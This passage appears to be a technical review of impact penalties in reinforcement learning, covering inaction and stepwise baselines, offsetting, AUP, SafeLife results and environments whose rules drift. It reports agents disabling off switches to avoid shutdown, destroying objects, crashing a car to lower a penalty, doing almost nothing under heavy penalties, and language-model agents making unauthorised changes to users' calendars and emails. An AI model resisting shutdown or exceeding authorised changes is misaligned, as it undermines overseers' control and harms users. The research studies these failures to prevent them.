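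Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses also passed in Sushi and Box, but it failed another test, in which the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the penalties that count only losses let the agent disable the switch, while those that count all differences did not. Under undiscounted unreachability, the agent left the switch alone and kept the vase safe, but it pushed the box into the corner. None of the measures tried with the inaction baseline passed all four tests.

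The starting-state baseline, by contrast, did well in Vase with every measure. The vase was whole at the start, so an agent that resists all change will protect it. Resisting all change also led the agent to take the diner's sushi off the belt.

### Rewarding the rescue for longer

Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to a gap in the task reward. The designer wants the vase to survive but rewards only a sign that the task is done, here the vase leaving the belt. The penalty is then the only part of the agent's reward that depends on whether the vase survives, and it is larger if the vase does.

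Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the agent could be rewarded for the result instead of the event, with 1 point for every step on which the vase is whole. In the calculation above, keeping the vase would then earn 1 − 0.5β per step after step 4, which is more than the zero earned from a broken vase as long as β is below 2. They argue that this is fair to ask of a designer, because specifying a task includes specifying which effects belong to it. This fix also leaves the agent free to undo effects that aren't part of its task, such as a door left open on the way out.

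Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding the agent for a task's finished state will work. A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty may also be large enough to make the agent pursue the rewarded states despite their side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward along the way. And an agent rewarded for as long as the vase stands has a reason to avoid being switched off.

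*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes another fix for tasks in which rewards are rare. Each time the agent earns a reward, the baseline world restarts from the agent's current state and continues with no-ops. In Vase, it would restart at step 2, with the vase safely off the belt. The vase then stays whole in both worlds, and the agent has nothing to offset.

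### Why doing nothing is best when there is no task

Offsetting is a problem with how the agent treats its own work. The inaction baseline is much better at keeping the agent from interfering with other people's work. There is a proof that it does this in deterministic worlds, where nothing happens by chance, when used with the future-task reward from the 2020 paper, which gives the agent reward for being able to carry out possible later tasks.

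To add the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy π′ from the start. After T steps the real agent is in state s and the reference agent is in s′. Both then set out for the goal state of some future task i by the quickest route. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent gets credit only when both are there. If N(s) is the number of steps needed from s, the value of the task is

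Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ to the power max(N(s), N(s′))

The slower of the agent and the reference agent determines the result, so the agent gets no extra reward for being closer to the goal than the reference agent, but gets less for being further away. For each task, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability that counts only losses.

Proposition 2 of the paper uses the definition of interference from the restaurant, where W(π) is the value of policy π when the agent has no task and receives only the auxiliary reward. In a deterministic world,

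W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π

The proof uses the fact that the larger of N(s) and N(s′) is at least N(s′). Since γ is less than 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number, so Vᵢ(s, s′) can't exceed γ to the power N(s′). An agent that follows π′ is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it gets this maximum for every task at every step. Adding up the tasks and steps preserves the inequality, so no policy does better than the baseline policy, and there is no interference incentive.

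In the two-state example of the dish on its plate, the agent without the baseline gained by holding the dish back because this kept the task "dish on plate" available, which added a term in F(0), the probability of that task. With the baseline, the reference agent faces an empty plate from the first step on and can never carry out that task, so the real agent gets no credit for being able to do it and the F(0) term disappears. Holding the dish back now adds only γ²β · F(1) to the first step's reward. If the task "empty plate" has any probability, this is less than the γβ · F(1) added by letting the diner eat.

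The proposition is consistent with agents putting the vase back under a discounted relative reachability penalty, because the definition of interference applies only to the starting state of a world without a task. In that world the agent has no reason to take the vase off the belt, so it never has a rescue to undo. When there is a task, the 50-point reward leads the agent to depart from the baseline, and the proposition doesn't cover what the penalty makes it do afterwards.

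The proof also assumes that s and s′ evolve under the same law. It does not matter which deterministic law that is. It could be the one the agent learned in training or one that the agent has never encountered, and the inequality would hold just as well. (Chance complicates the argument, since there is then more than one way the baseline world could have gone.)

### Responsibility and knowledge

One objection is that indifference to outside change isn't a weakness, because the inaction baseline is supposed to ignore such change. An agent penalized for every change in the world would again take people's food, as in the restaurant example. Krakovna and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent doesn't cause them, so they don't count as its side effects. The baseline policy is there to filter them out.

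A commenter on the 2020 post, adamShimi, asked whether an impact measure should also judge the default, since the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes a death that the agent could have prevented. Vika answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, and that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. If nobody had deployed the agent and someone had died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact. She added that "killing someone by not doing something" implies responsibility, while "someone dying while you are doing nothing" does not. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance.

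This is mostly right as an account of responsibility. One can dispute whether an agent that could easily have saved someone is blameless, and the asteroid example makes that dispute hard to avoid. But a penalty for side effects has to separate what the agent did from what would have happened anyway, and comparing with inaction is a reasonable way to do that. It would be unfair to criticise the comparison for not preventing changes the agent didn't cause, since that isn't its purpose.

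Relying on an impact penalty to handle drift in the environment causes trouble. The robust guarantee depends on whether the true transition law is in the uncertainty set, regardless of whether the agent or something else moved it out.

Suppose the agent in Vase has trained with a belt that moves one square per step, and its uncertainty set allows for a belt that sometimes sticks but not for a faster one. A technician then doubles the belt's speed, and the agent follows its usual plan. At step 1, it moves next to the belt while the vase moves from the first square to the third. At step 2, it steps onto the second square, where the vase would have been at the old speed, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The vase would also have broken at step 2 if the agent had done nothing, so under the true inaction baseline it adds nothing to the penalty. The agent isn't responsible for the speed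 change, but it has failed at its task, its model is wrong, and its uncertainty set doesn't include the belt's true behavior. The penalty is still the same as if the agent had stood still and the vase had broken at the old speed.

In practice the agent would have to compute the baseline from its own model, which still has the old speed. After steps 2 and 3, the model predicts an intact vase in the baseline, but the agent observes a broken one. The agent is therefore penalized 0.5β twice for something the technician did. From step 4 on, the vase is broken in the model's baseline too, so the penalty disappears even though the model is as wrong as before. Someone could use this mismatch as a warning that the law has changed, but the penalty only subtracts it from the reward.

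The inaction baseline also doesn't encourage the agent to keep the law where it was. If the agent could slow the belt down again, the belt would still be fast in the baseline world, so any measure that counts all differences could penalize the agent for restoring the old speed. An office robot could likewise be penalized for polishing a worn floor. There are good reasons to want this, since an agent that reverses technicians' decisions whenever they make its model less accurate would be a nuisance or worse. But it means that an agent can have no impact under this baseline and still be acting in a world its designer never planned for.

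## An open door and a moving car: comparing each action with doing nothing

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that saves a vase from falling off a conveyor belt keeps being penalized for the rescue, so it may put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues avoid this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the effect of each action with that of doing nothing for that one step. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

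### The AUP formula

In its stepwise form, attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares the value of each auxiliary goal after an action with its value after a no-op. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

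The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. The designer can therefore divide it by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the task reward, and λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did in the earlier formulas.

In the room with two vases, each auxiliary goal is worth 10 points while its vase is whole. If the robot breaks the left vase, one goal drops to 0, so the penalty is 10 and the scale is 20. With λ = 0.67, the robot loses about 0.34 points. If it then does nothing, it loses no more points, because the left vase is broken whether or not it acts.

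Turner and colleagues think of reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward function, watches what the agent does, and corrects the reward. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the expensive equipment it would need. They therefore want the agent to remain able to pursue the correct goal even though nobody has written it down yet, and they hope that preserving its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will achieve this.

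The formula uses absolute differences because the designer also has to remain able to make the correction. An agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

### Starting again from the present

The stepwise comparison has a simple structure. If s is the actual state before the agent's latest action, the two states to compare are

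what follows from s if the agent takes action a, and

what follows from s if the agent does nothing.

Both sides of the comparison start from the current state of the world, s. If the office floor has been wearing down all winter, that wear is already in s, so it is present on both sides. An agent that does nothing incurs a penalty of exactly zero, however far the world has moved from its starting state and whatever law now governs it.

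The inaction baseline also ignores the wear, but computing it requires simulating a second office from the day the robot was switched on. Vika points out that the stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, while the inaction baseline also requires the number of steps since the start. This makes the stepwise penalty easier to use with standard reinforcement learning.

Drift can still affect the penalty for the robot's own actions. Suppose a single auxiliary goal is worth 10 points while the contents of the box are whole and nothing once they break. If the robot steps onto the polished strip and slips with probability p, the goal is worth 10(1 − p) on average, compared with 10 if it stands still. After scaling, the penalty is λp. With λ = 0.67, it rises from about 0.03 to 0.20 when the true slip probability rises from 0.05 to 0.30, but only if the robot knows the new probability.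 A robot using last autumn's estimate still deducts 0.03. The robot isn't penalized for the wear on the floor in either case.

Turner and colleagues treat every baseline, including the starting state, as an assumption about what people have arranged. Using the inaction baseline means assuming that people have put the world's processes in order. With the stepwise baseline, those processes can keep adjusting to what the agent does. For example, if a robot moves a shelf and the staff change their routes to suit, the next comparison starts from a present that includes the new routes.

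### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

Comparing only a single step misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building. Right afterwards, the vase is still whole in the air. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing. The agent simulates one from the state after its action and another from the state after a no-op. The vase breaks in the first and stays on the roof in the second, so the agent can be penalized for the damage when it lets go.

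Krakovna and colleagues combine the whole rollout into one number. If sₖ is the state after k steps of doing nothing and Vᵢ is the value of auxiliary goal i, the rollout value is

RVᵢ(s) = (1 − γ) · (Vᵢ(s₀) + γVᵢ(s₁) + γ²Vᵢ(s₂) + …)

Suppose a goal is worth 10 points until the vase hits the ground and 0 afterwards, because the agent could still catch the vase while it is falling. If the vase lands three steps after the agent drops it and γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 10 × (1 − 0.9³), or 2.71. Without the drop it is 10, so the agent is penalized for a difference of 7.29.

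The example depends on the agent still being able to catch the vase. If the agent could not, a measure of what it can still achieve would fall as soon as it let go of the vase, even without a rollout. Rollouts are needed when the agent could still prevent the damage but might not.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an off switch. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step makes the discounted total of this reward 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the total is 249. A one-step comparison therefore penalizes disabling the switch by only 1, while a comparison with continued inaction, which leads to shutdown, penalizes it by about 250.

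Their planning agents compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Lindner and colleagues object to using inaction for the rollout at all. If the rollout has an agent do nothing after it jumps, the agent can't plan its landing, so a safe jump may look like an accident. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

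### Five gridworlds from 2019

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. Four are already familiar: *Options* has a crate that can get stuck in a corner, as in Box; *Offset* has a vase on a belt; *Correction* has the off switch; and *Interference* has the pallet moving towards a person. In the fifth, *Damage*, the agent can bump into a person pacing across the room.

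The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. It received 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect. The best the agent could do in Correction was leave the task unfinished, because it could reach the goal only by disabling the switch.

The researchers then changed one part of AUP at a time, including the baseline, to see which parts mattered. Most of the agents planned ahead as in the pallet test. The exceptions were the ordinary agent, which had no penalty, and the model-free version of AUP, which learned by trial and error and compared single steps without rollouts.

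| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
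| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only the full method passed all five tests. Relative reachability failed two, but it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their own choices of baseline and of which changes to count, so the results are stronger evidence for those choices than for auxiliary goals being better than reachability.

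Surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the model-free agent behave cautiously. This supports the researchers' hope that the ability to pursue one goal correlates with the ability to pursue many others, at least in rooms this small.

The weight λ also had an upper limit of 1. Once the agent reaches its goal, the episode ends and every auxiliary goal is worth 0. The penalty then equals the scale, so the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent never finishes a task. The researchers suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can fail, because one reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

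Whether a starting-state penalty leads the agent to disable its off-switch is less settled than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled the switch, but in the same environment, all of Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state penalties kept the agent from doing so. The two groups computed their penalties differently, which evidently matters. Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise result for this environment because their method for computing rollouts assumed a deterministic world. In Vase, however, the stepwise baseline succeeded with every deviation measure they tried.

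The pallet test is the most relevant to outside change. AUP passed because the agent had no reason to stop a movement it hadn't caused. But the pallet moved by a fixed rule, which the planning agents knew perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that AUP can leave outside change alone, but it doesn't test how AUP behaves under drift.

In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reported that AUP also worked in larger worlds such as SafeLife. He did not claim to have found a method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power. In a comment on Vika's post, he also said that an agent could break vases on the other side of the planet without changing its own ability to pursue its goals, in which case AUP would miss the damage.

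### The door and the wind

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues published an example in which the stepwise baseline misses an effect of the agent's own action. The agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. The wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

Let D be the penalty for one broken vase, ignoring all other differences. When the agent opens the door, the wind breaks the vase in the inaction rollout. If the agent had stayed inside and done nothing, the vase would have remained whole, so the agent receives a penalty of D.

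The next comparison starts with the door already open. The vase will break whether the agent walks away or does nothing, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but does not cancel the penalty of D that the agent has already received. If the penalty counts all differences, as AUP's does, closing the door adds a second D, because the vase is now whole when it would otherwise have broken.

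| Penalty | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | D | D |
| Stepwise baseline, all differences | D | 2D |
| Inaction baseline | D at every step after the vase breaks | 0 |

Closing the door takes an extra step, so the agent has no reason to do it under either stepwise penalty. The inaction baseline gives it a reason, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never left the house.

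The example blurs the line between changes the agent causes and changes it doesn't. The wind knocks over the vase, but only because the agent opened the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for opening the door, but from then on it treats the coming accident as a change the agent doesn't cause, like wear on a floor.

If the rollout is wrong, the agent may never be penalized. Suppose the agent learned its model when the winds were too weak to move a vase, and they have since become stronger. The model predicts an intact vase whether or not the agent opens the door, so the agent receives no penalty for opening it. After the vase breaks, the next comparison starts from a house with a broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it broken either. An agent that used the same model for an inaction baseline would expect an intact vase and would be penalized when it observed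 a broken one, but by then it would be too late to save the vase by closing the door.

Vika gives a similar example with more at stake. An agent driving along a straight road has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps moving without further action. Ahead, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent incurs the same penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, it will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no incentive to brake and would probably be penalized for braking.

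A commenter, adamShimi, suggested comparing both possible next states with the current one, in which the pedestrian is still alive. Turner said he liked this idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. An agent that is on and could stay on would count letting someone turn it off as a very large change.

### When doing nothing means crashing

In the red-light example, the agent was penalized once for the collision, but an agent may receive no penalty at all if doing nothing is dangerous from the start. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent driving on a winding road. At any moment, a no-op means nobody steers and the car crashes. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

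The AUP formula gives an even stranger result. Suppose the auxiliary goals are worth 100 points in total while the car is on the road, and 10 of those points depend on the coffee. After a crash, the coffee goals are worth 0 and the others are worth 1 in total. The no-op leads to the crash, so the scale is 1. With λ = 0.67, the deductions are as follows.

| Action | Penalty before scaling | Points deducted |
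|---|---|---|
| Steer and keep the coffee | 10 + 89 = 99 | about 66 |
| Steer and spill the coffee | 0 + 89 = 89 | about 60 |
| Do nothing and crash | 0 | 0 |

Steering safely gets the largest penalty because its outcome differs most from a crash. Spilling the coffee reduces the penalty. If the task reward for staying on the road is too small to outweigh these penalties, the agent scores highest by crashing. Scaling the penalties differently would change the amounts but not their order. A penalty that counts only losses removes the incentive to crash, but it still doesn't penalize spilling the coffee.

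Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway. They consider the problem worst for the stepwise baseline, since it compares each action with doing nothing from a moment when the car is already moving. The inaction baseline, which compares with doing nothing from the start, helps if the car was parked when the agent started. But if a person hands over the controls at full speed, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash.

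The obvious solution is to replace the no-op with something safer, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy, but this takes time and isn't always possible. They think researchers must solve this problem before they can use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. Turner proposed training a less capable policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent's actions with that.

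Another possible default is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for an agent that can delegate any step to a human. There, always delegating is a standard for judging the agent's performance, but a designer could also use it as the baseline for an impact penalty. Someone still has to check that any of these defaults remains safe, since a change in the road can make even a sensible one dangerous.

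### Which earlier effects the agent should undo

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset the agent's earlier action, but people want only the first. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the difference depends on the purpose of the task. In the belt example, the task is to save the vase, so the agent shouldn't undo the rescue. Opening the door is only a way to get to the shop, and breaking the vase isn't part of that task, so the agent should prevent it by closing the door.

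The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting. Turner and colleagues had a good reason to accept this, since the inaction version of AUP did put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues had used the stepwise baseline earlier, but in 2020 they recommended running the baseline from the start. This allows the agent to offset anything, so the effects people want have to be protected through the task reward.

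Lindner and colleagues find neither baseline satisfactory, because one prevents useful offsetting and the other permits harmful offsetting. They also doubt that the task reward can correct for these flaws, so they conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

Vika's hybrid baseline, which restarts at each task reward, partly solves the problem because it still lets the agent undo side effects before the next reward. But if the agent reaches the shop with the door open and the wind hasn't yet broken the vase, the restarted baseline also has an open door, so the vase breaks there too. Vika therefore adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, so that the agent is still penalized for damage that hasn't happened yet.

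The stepwise baseline remains in use despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, for example, pairs it with a penalty intended only for negative effects. The choice of baseline matters less for outside change than for the agent's own past actions. If the model is correct, a floor that wears out regardless of what the agent does adds nothing to the penalty under any of these baselines, including the hybrid.

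Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of offsetting with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to undo its earlier effects, except those that follow from achieving its goal. In the belt example, the vase survives because the agent has taken it off the belt, so its survival would be protected. In the door example, reaching the shop does not cause the vase to break, so the agent could close the door. The method works only for tasks with a distinct goal state, and it needs a graph that describes the environment correctly. A graph drawn before the winds grew stronger may have no arrow from the open door to the broken vase.

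## SafeLife: an impact penalty in a world that changes by itself

The gridworlds described so far are rooms with a few dozen possible states, where at most one or two things move besides the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turned Conway's Game of Life into a game for a reinforcement learning agent, to test side effects in a less orderly world. Patterns in the game can grow, spread and collapse without the agent. AUP had its first large test in SafeLife.

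### Cells that live and die

The Game of Life takes place on a grid of living and dead cells, which all update together at each step. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of the eight cells around it are alive. A living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. Every other cell stays as it is. A square block of four living cells, for example, never changes, because each of the four has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside the block has more than two.

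SafeLife puts an agent on such a board. The agent can move in four directions and can create or remove a living cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. The board also contains fragile green patterns, often right beside the cells the agent has to work on. Damaging them does not affect the reward, so a careless agent will tend to wreck them.

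Some boards have spawners, which randomly create living yellow cells next to themselves. These cells follow the ordinary rules and can form patterns that spread much further.

Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by comparing the board at the end of the episode with an inaction baseline. Because spawners make many baseline boards possible, the program runs both the actual board and the baseline board for another 1,000 steps and averages the distribution of cells of each colour. It then computes the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total penalty for rearranging one distribution into the other. Moving a cell by k squares adds tanh(k/5), which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten, and a missing or extra cell adds 1. They use this score only for testing, because an agent that trained on it would need a full simulation of its world and would be training on the same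 measure used to evaluate it.

### A starting-state penalty meets the spawners

For training, Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty that needs no simulation. The agent loses λ points whenever a cell departs from its starting state and gets them back if it restores the cell. This helped a little on boards without spawners. When the task was to remove red cells, setting λ to 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

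The same removal task on boards with spawners went as follows.

| Weight λ | Share of task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 131 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 988 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 998 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1,001 |

Random variation alone gives a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agent with no penalty left the yellow patterns mostly undisturbed. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent destroyed most of them, because every new yellow cell was a departure from the starting state. Wainwright and Eckersley add that such an agent will destroy the spawners themselves if it is placed in a region that is otherwise empty. This is the same problem as in the example of the diner's sushi. However, the interference depended on the task. When the agent had to create patterns instead of removing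 them, yellow side effects stayed near 0.1 for weights up to 1.

Someone who looked only at the green column would conclude that a weight of 0.5 made the agent safer. This matters for AUP because its SafeLife test counted only green cells.

### AUP with a single learned goal

In the earlier gridworlds, AUP could assign a random reward to every state and keep a table of how well the agent could pursue it. SafeLife has billions of states, so no agent could fill in such a table. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the table with neural networks.

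Their agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, recording images of the board. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward regardless of what it represented. Over the next million steps, another network learned Q_aux(s, a), an estimate of how much of this reward the agent could collect after taking action a in state s. The researchers then froze that network and trained the agent for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, using Q_aux as the only auxiliary value and omitting the scaling. They raised the weight λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training so that the agent could learn its task before the penalty became large.

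This version compares single steps without simulating anything, so yellow cells already on the board cancel out. But Q_aux estimates future reward, so it depends on how the board will develop. Any information the agent has about the transition law is in the weights of a network that stopped training before the agent began to train on the penalty.

### Three quiet tasks and one with spawners

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an ordinary agent trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and with an agent that had a starting-state penalty. They generated sets of eight boards, usually four sets per task, and trained each kind of agent several times on every set. Only the last of the four tasks has spawners; in the other three, nothing on the board changes until the agent disturbs it.

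| Task | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | Starting-state penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | higher | 28% | also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns, easy | about equal | about 75% | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

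The easy creation task is essentially the spawner task without the spawners, so these two rows are the best to compare. AUP's side effects were 28% of PPO's on the quiet boards and 39% on the boards with spawners. The random cells seem to have weakened the penalty somewhat, but it still prevented more than half of the damage. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned their settings only on the easy creation task, and the agents in the spawner task practised on quiet boards for two million steps.

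The last column is better evidence that the choice of baseline matters. On quiet boards, a starting-state penalty worked well, and in two of the three tasks it prevented more side effects than AUP did. On boards with spawners, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and achieved almost nothing.

Oddly, AUP earned more reward than an agent with no penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may also have guided learning, in which case some of the gain has little to do with side effects. They were also surprised that one auxiliary goal was enough and that four or eight did not improve the results. Their explanation is that destroying a pattern reduces what an agent can achieve under many different goals, so the loss can be detected with almost any one of them.

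The side-effect score covered only green cells, so we can't tell from it whether the AUP agent left the yellow patterns alone. That agent had less reason to destroy them than the starting-state agent did, since it wasn't penalized for ignoring them. But the 2019 results show that an agent can destroy nearly everything yellow while its side-effect score for green cells improves.

### The same rules in training and evaluation

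Turner and colleagues scored their agents on the boards the agents had trained on. In separate runs on the easy creation task, they varied the number of boards, up to a new one for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of boards, but even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO did. This is some evidence that AUP can cope with unfamiliar boards, but it covers only boards that do not change by themselves.

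The rules stayed the same in all of these runs. Three living neighbours brought a dead cell to life in the last episode just as in the first, and the spawners kept working in the same way. A new board changed only the starting state. The spawners did cause exogenous change, but under a fixed transition law, because "create cells at random" is itself a rule that an agent can learn. AUP's success in the spawner task therefore shows that a penalty can largely separate the agent's effects from exogenous change when the law stays the same, but it is not evidence about drift, where the law itself changes.

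A test of drift would have to change the rules after training. Suppose a dead cell now comes to life when it has two or three living neighbours. A green block of four cells has eight dead cells along its sides, each with exactly two living neighbours, so all eight come to life at the next step and the block grows to twelve cells. An agent standing idle on the other side of the board incurs no AUP penalty for this. Its SafeLife score is also perfect, because the board without the agent would have followed the new rule too.

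So the agent would have no measured side effects even though everything it had learned about green blocks was wrong. If it did act, its penalty would come from a frozen network that still estimated values under the old rule. An uncertainty set defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence would not help either, because the old rule gives an undisturbed block zero probability of growing.

The earlier gridworlds have the same limitation, since the sushi belt and the moving pallet each followed one rule throughout. Most of those experiments also relied on a perfect simulator, which must follow the same rules as the world at every step, so they rule out drift by design. The researchers scored the agents that learned by trial and error in the same rooms where those agents had learned. These tests therefore vary the state of the world but not its rules, which is not a fault in studies of incentives.

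This gap would matter for a proposal in Turner's dissertation. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep the values it learned for each job. In a later, more ambitious job, AUP would use those values to penalize the agent for making a mess or interfering with the equipment. The proposal is appealing because it provides useful auxiliary goals without requiring the designer to list every possible side effect. But the longer the agent keeps these values, the more the way the world works may have changed since it learned them.

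### From still boards to moving ones

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) comes closest to a test under a new law. The researchers trained a safety agent whose only reward was for avoiding side effects. Another agent learned the actual task and received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from the safety agent's. In some runs, the safety agent had trained only on still boards and, without further training, guided an agent on boards that change by themselves. The researchers tested the resulting agents on 100 boards not used in training.

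According to Miret and colleagues, the borrowed safety agents did about as well as ones trained from scratch, although the latter did slightly better in the creation task on changing boards. Subtracting an impact penalty directly from the reward worked about as well as a borrowed safety agent in that creation task. But in the removal task on changing boards, the penalized agent caused few side effects because it did very little, and it failed to solve the task.

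This is a harder test than scoring agents on familiar boards, because the safety agent had never dealt with patterns that change on their own. But both kinds of board followed the same rules, and the agent doing the task had trained on changing ones. The experiment shows that caution learned on boards where patterns don't change on their own can carry over to boards where they do, when the rules are the same.

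### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly moved to other questions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* tested its stepwise penalty in a gridworld where the agent can smash water vats, some with a person trapped inside. In the simplest room, which has no trapped person, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from about 4% to over 99%. In a room with a trapped person, the agent without the penalty freed them by accident on its way to the goal in 99% of episodes. The penalty alone reduced rescues to under 1%, because a rescue requires smashing the vat. Adding a reward for empathy brought them back to over 99%. The trapped person never moves, so these rooms don't test how the penalty handles changes the agent didn't cause.

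*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in language-model agents but doesn't train the agents to avoid them. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorized. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent made a change not on the list, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel one. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. To score a run, a program replays the agent's changes on the task's fixed starting state. Nothing else changes during the run; for example, no colleague reschedules a meeting while the agent works. This makes the scoring reproducible, but it leaves out the problem that inaction baselines are meant to solve.

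*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does apply an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary values with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller models. The penalty on action a is

Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The weight of the penalty rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward, and the violation rate came out close to the chosen target.

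This method also guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes for any sequence of situations, so a change in the transition law does not by itself void the guarantee. That is an advantage over a guarantee that depends on an uncertainty set. But the guarantee requires that somebody observes the bad outcomes and that sufficiently cautious behaviour remains safe. If drift makes the default action harmful, as on the winding road where letting go of the wheel causes a crash, a heavier penalty pushes the agent towards the harm. The guarantee also limits how often things go wrong, but does not keep the world inside the set of laws the agent planned for.

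*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares an action with a default, and subtracts a penalty for the action's harm rate relative to that reference action. But as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a side-effect penalty in an environment whose transition law changes. More broadly, Tomashevskiy (2026) notes in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that existing approaches to safe reinforcement learning typically assume a stationary environment, one whose transition law stays fixed.

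Researchers also long lacked suitable test worlds. *NS-Gym* (2025) reported a lack of standard benchmarks for decision problems whose law changes over time, and introduced a toolkit for building them. A researcher could now train an agent with each baseline, change the law during deployment, and record both the penalty and the agent's prediction errors.

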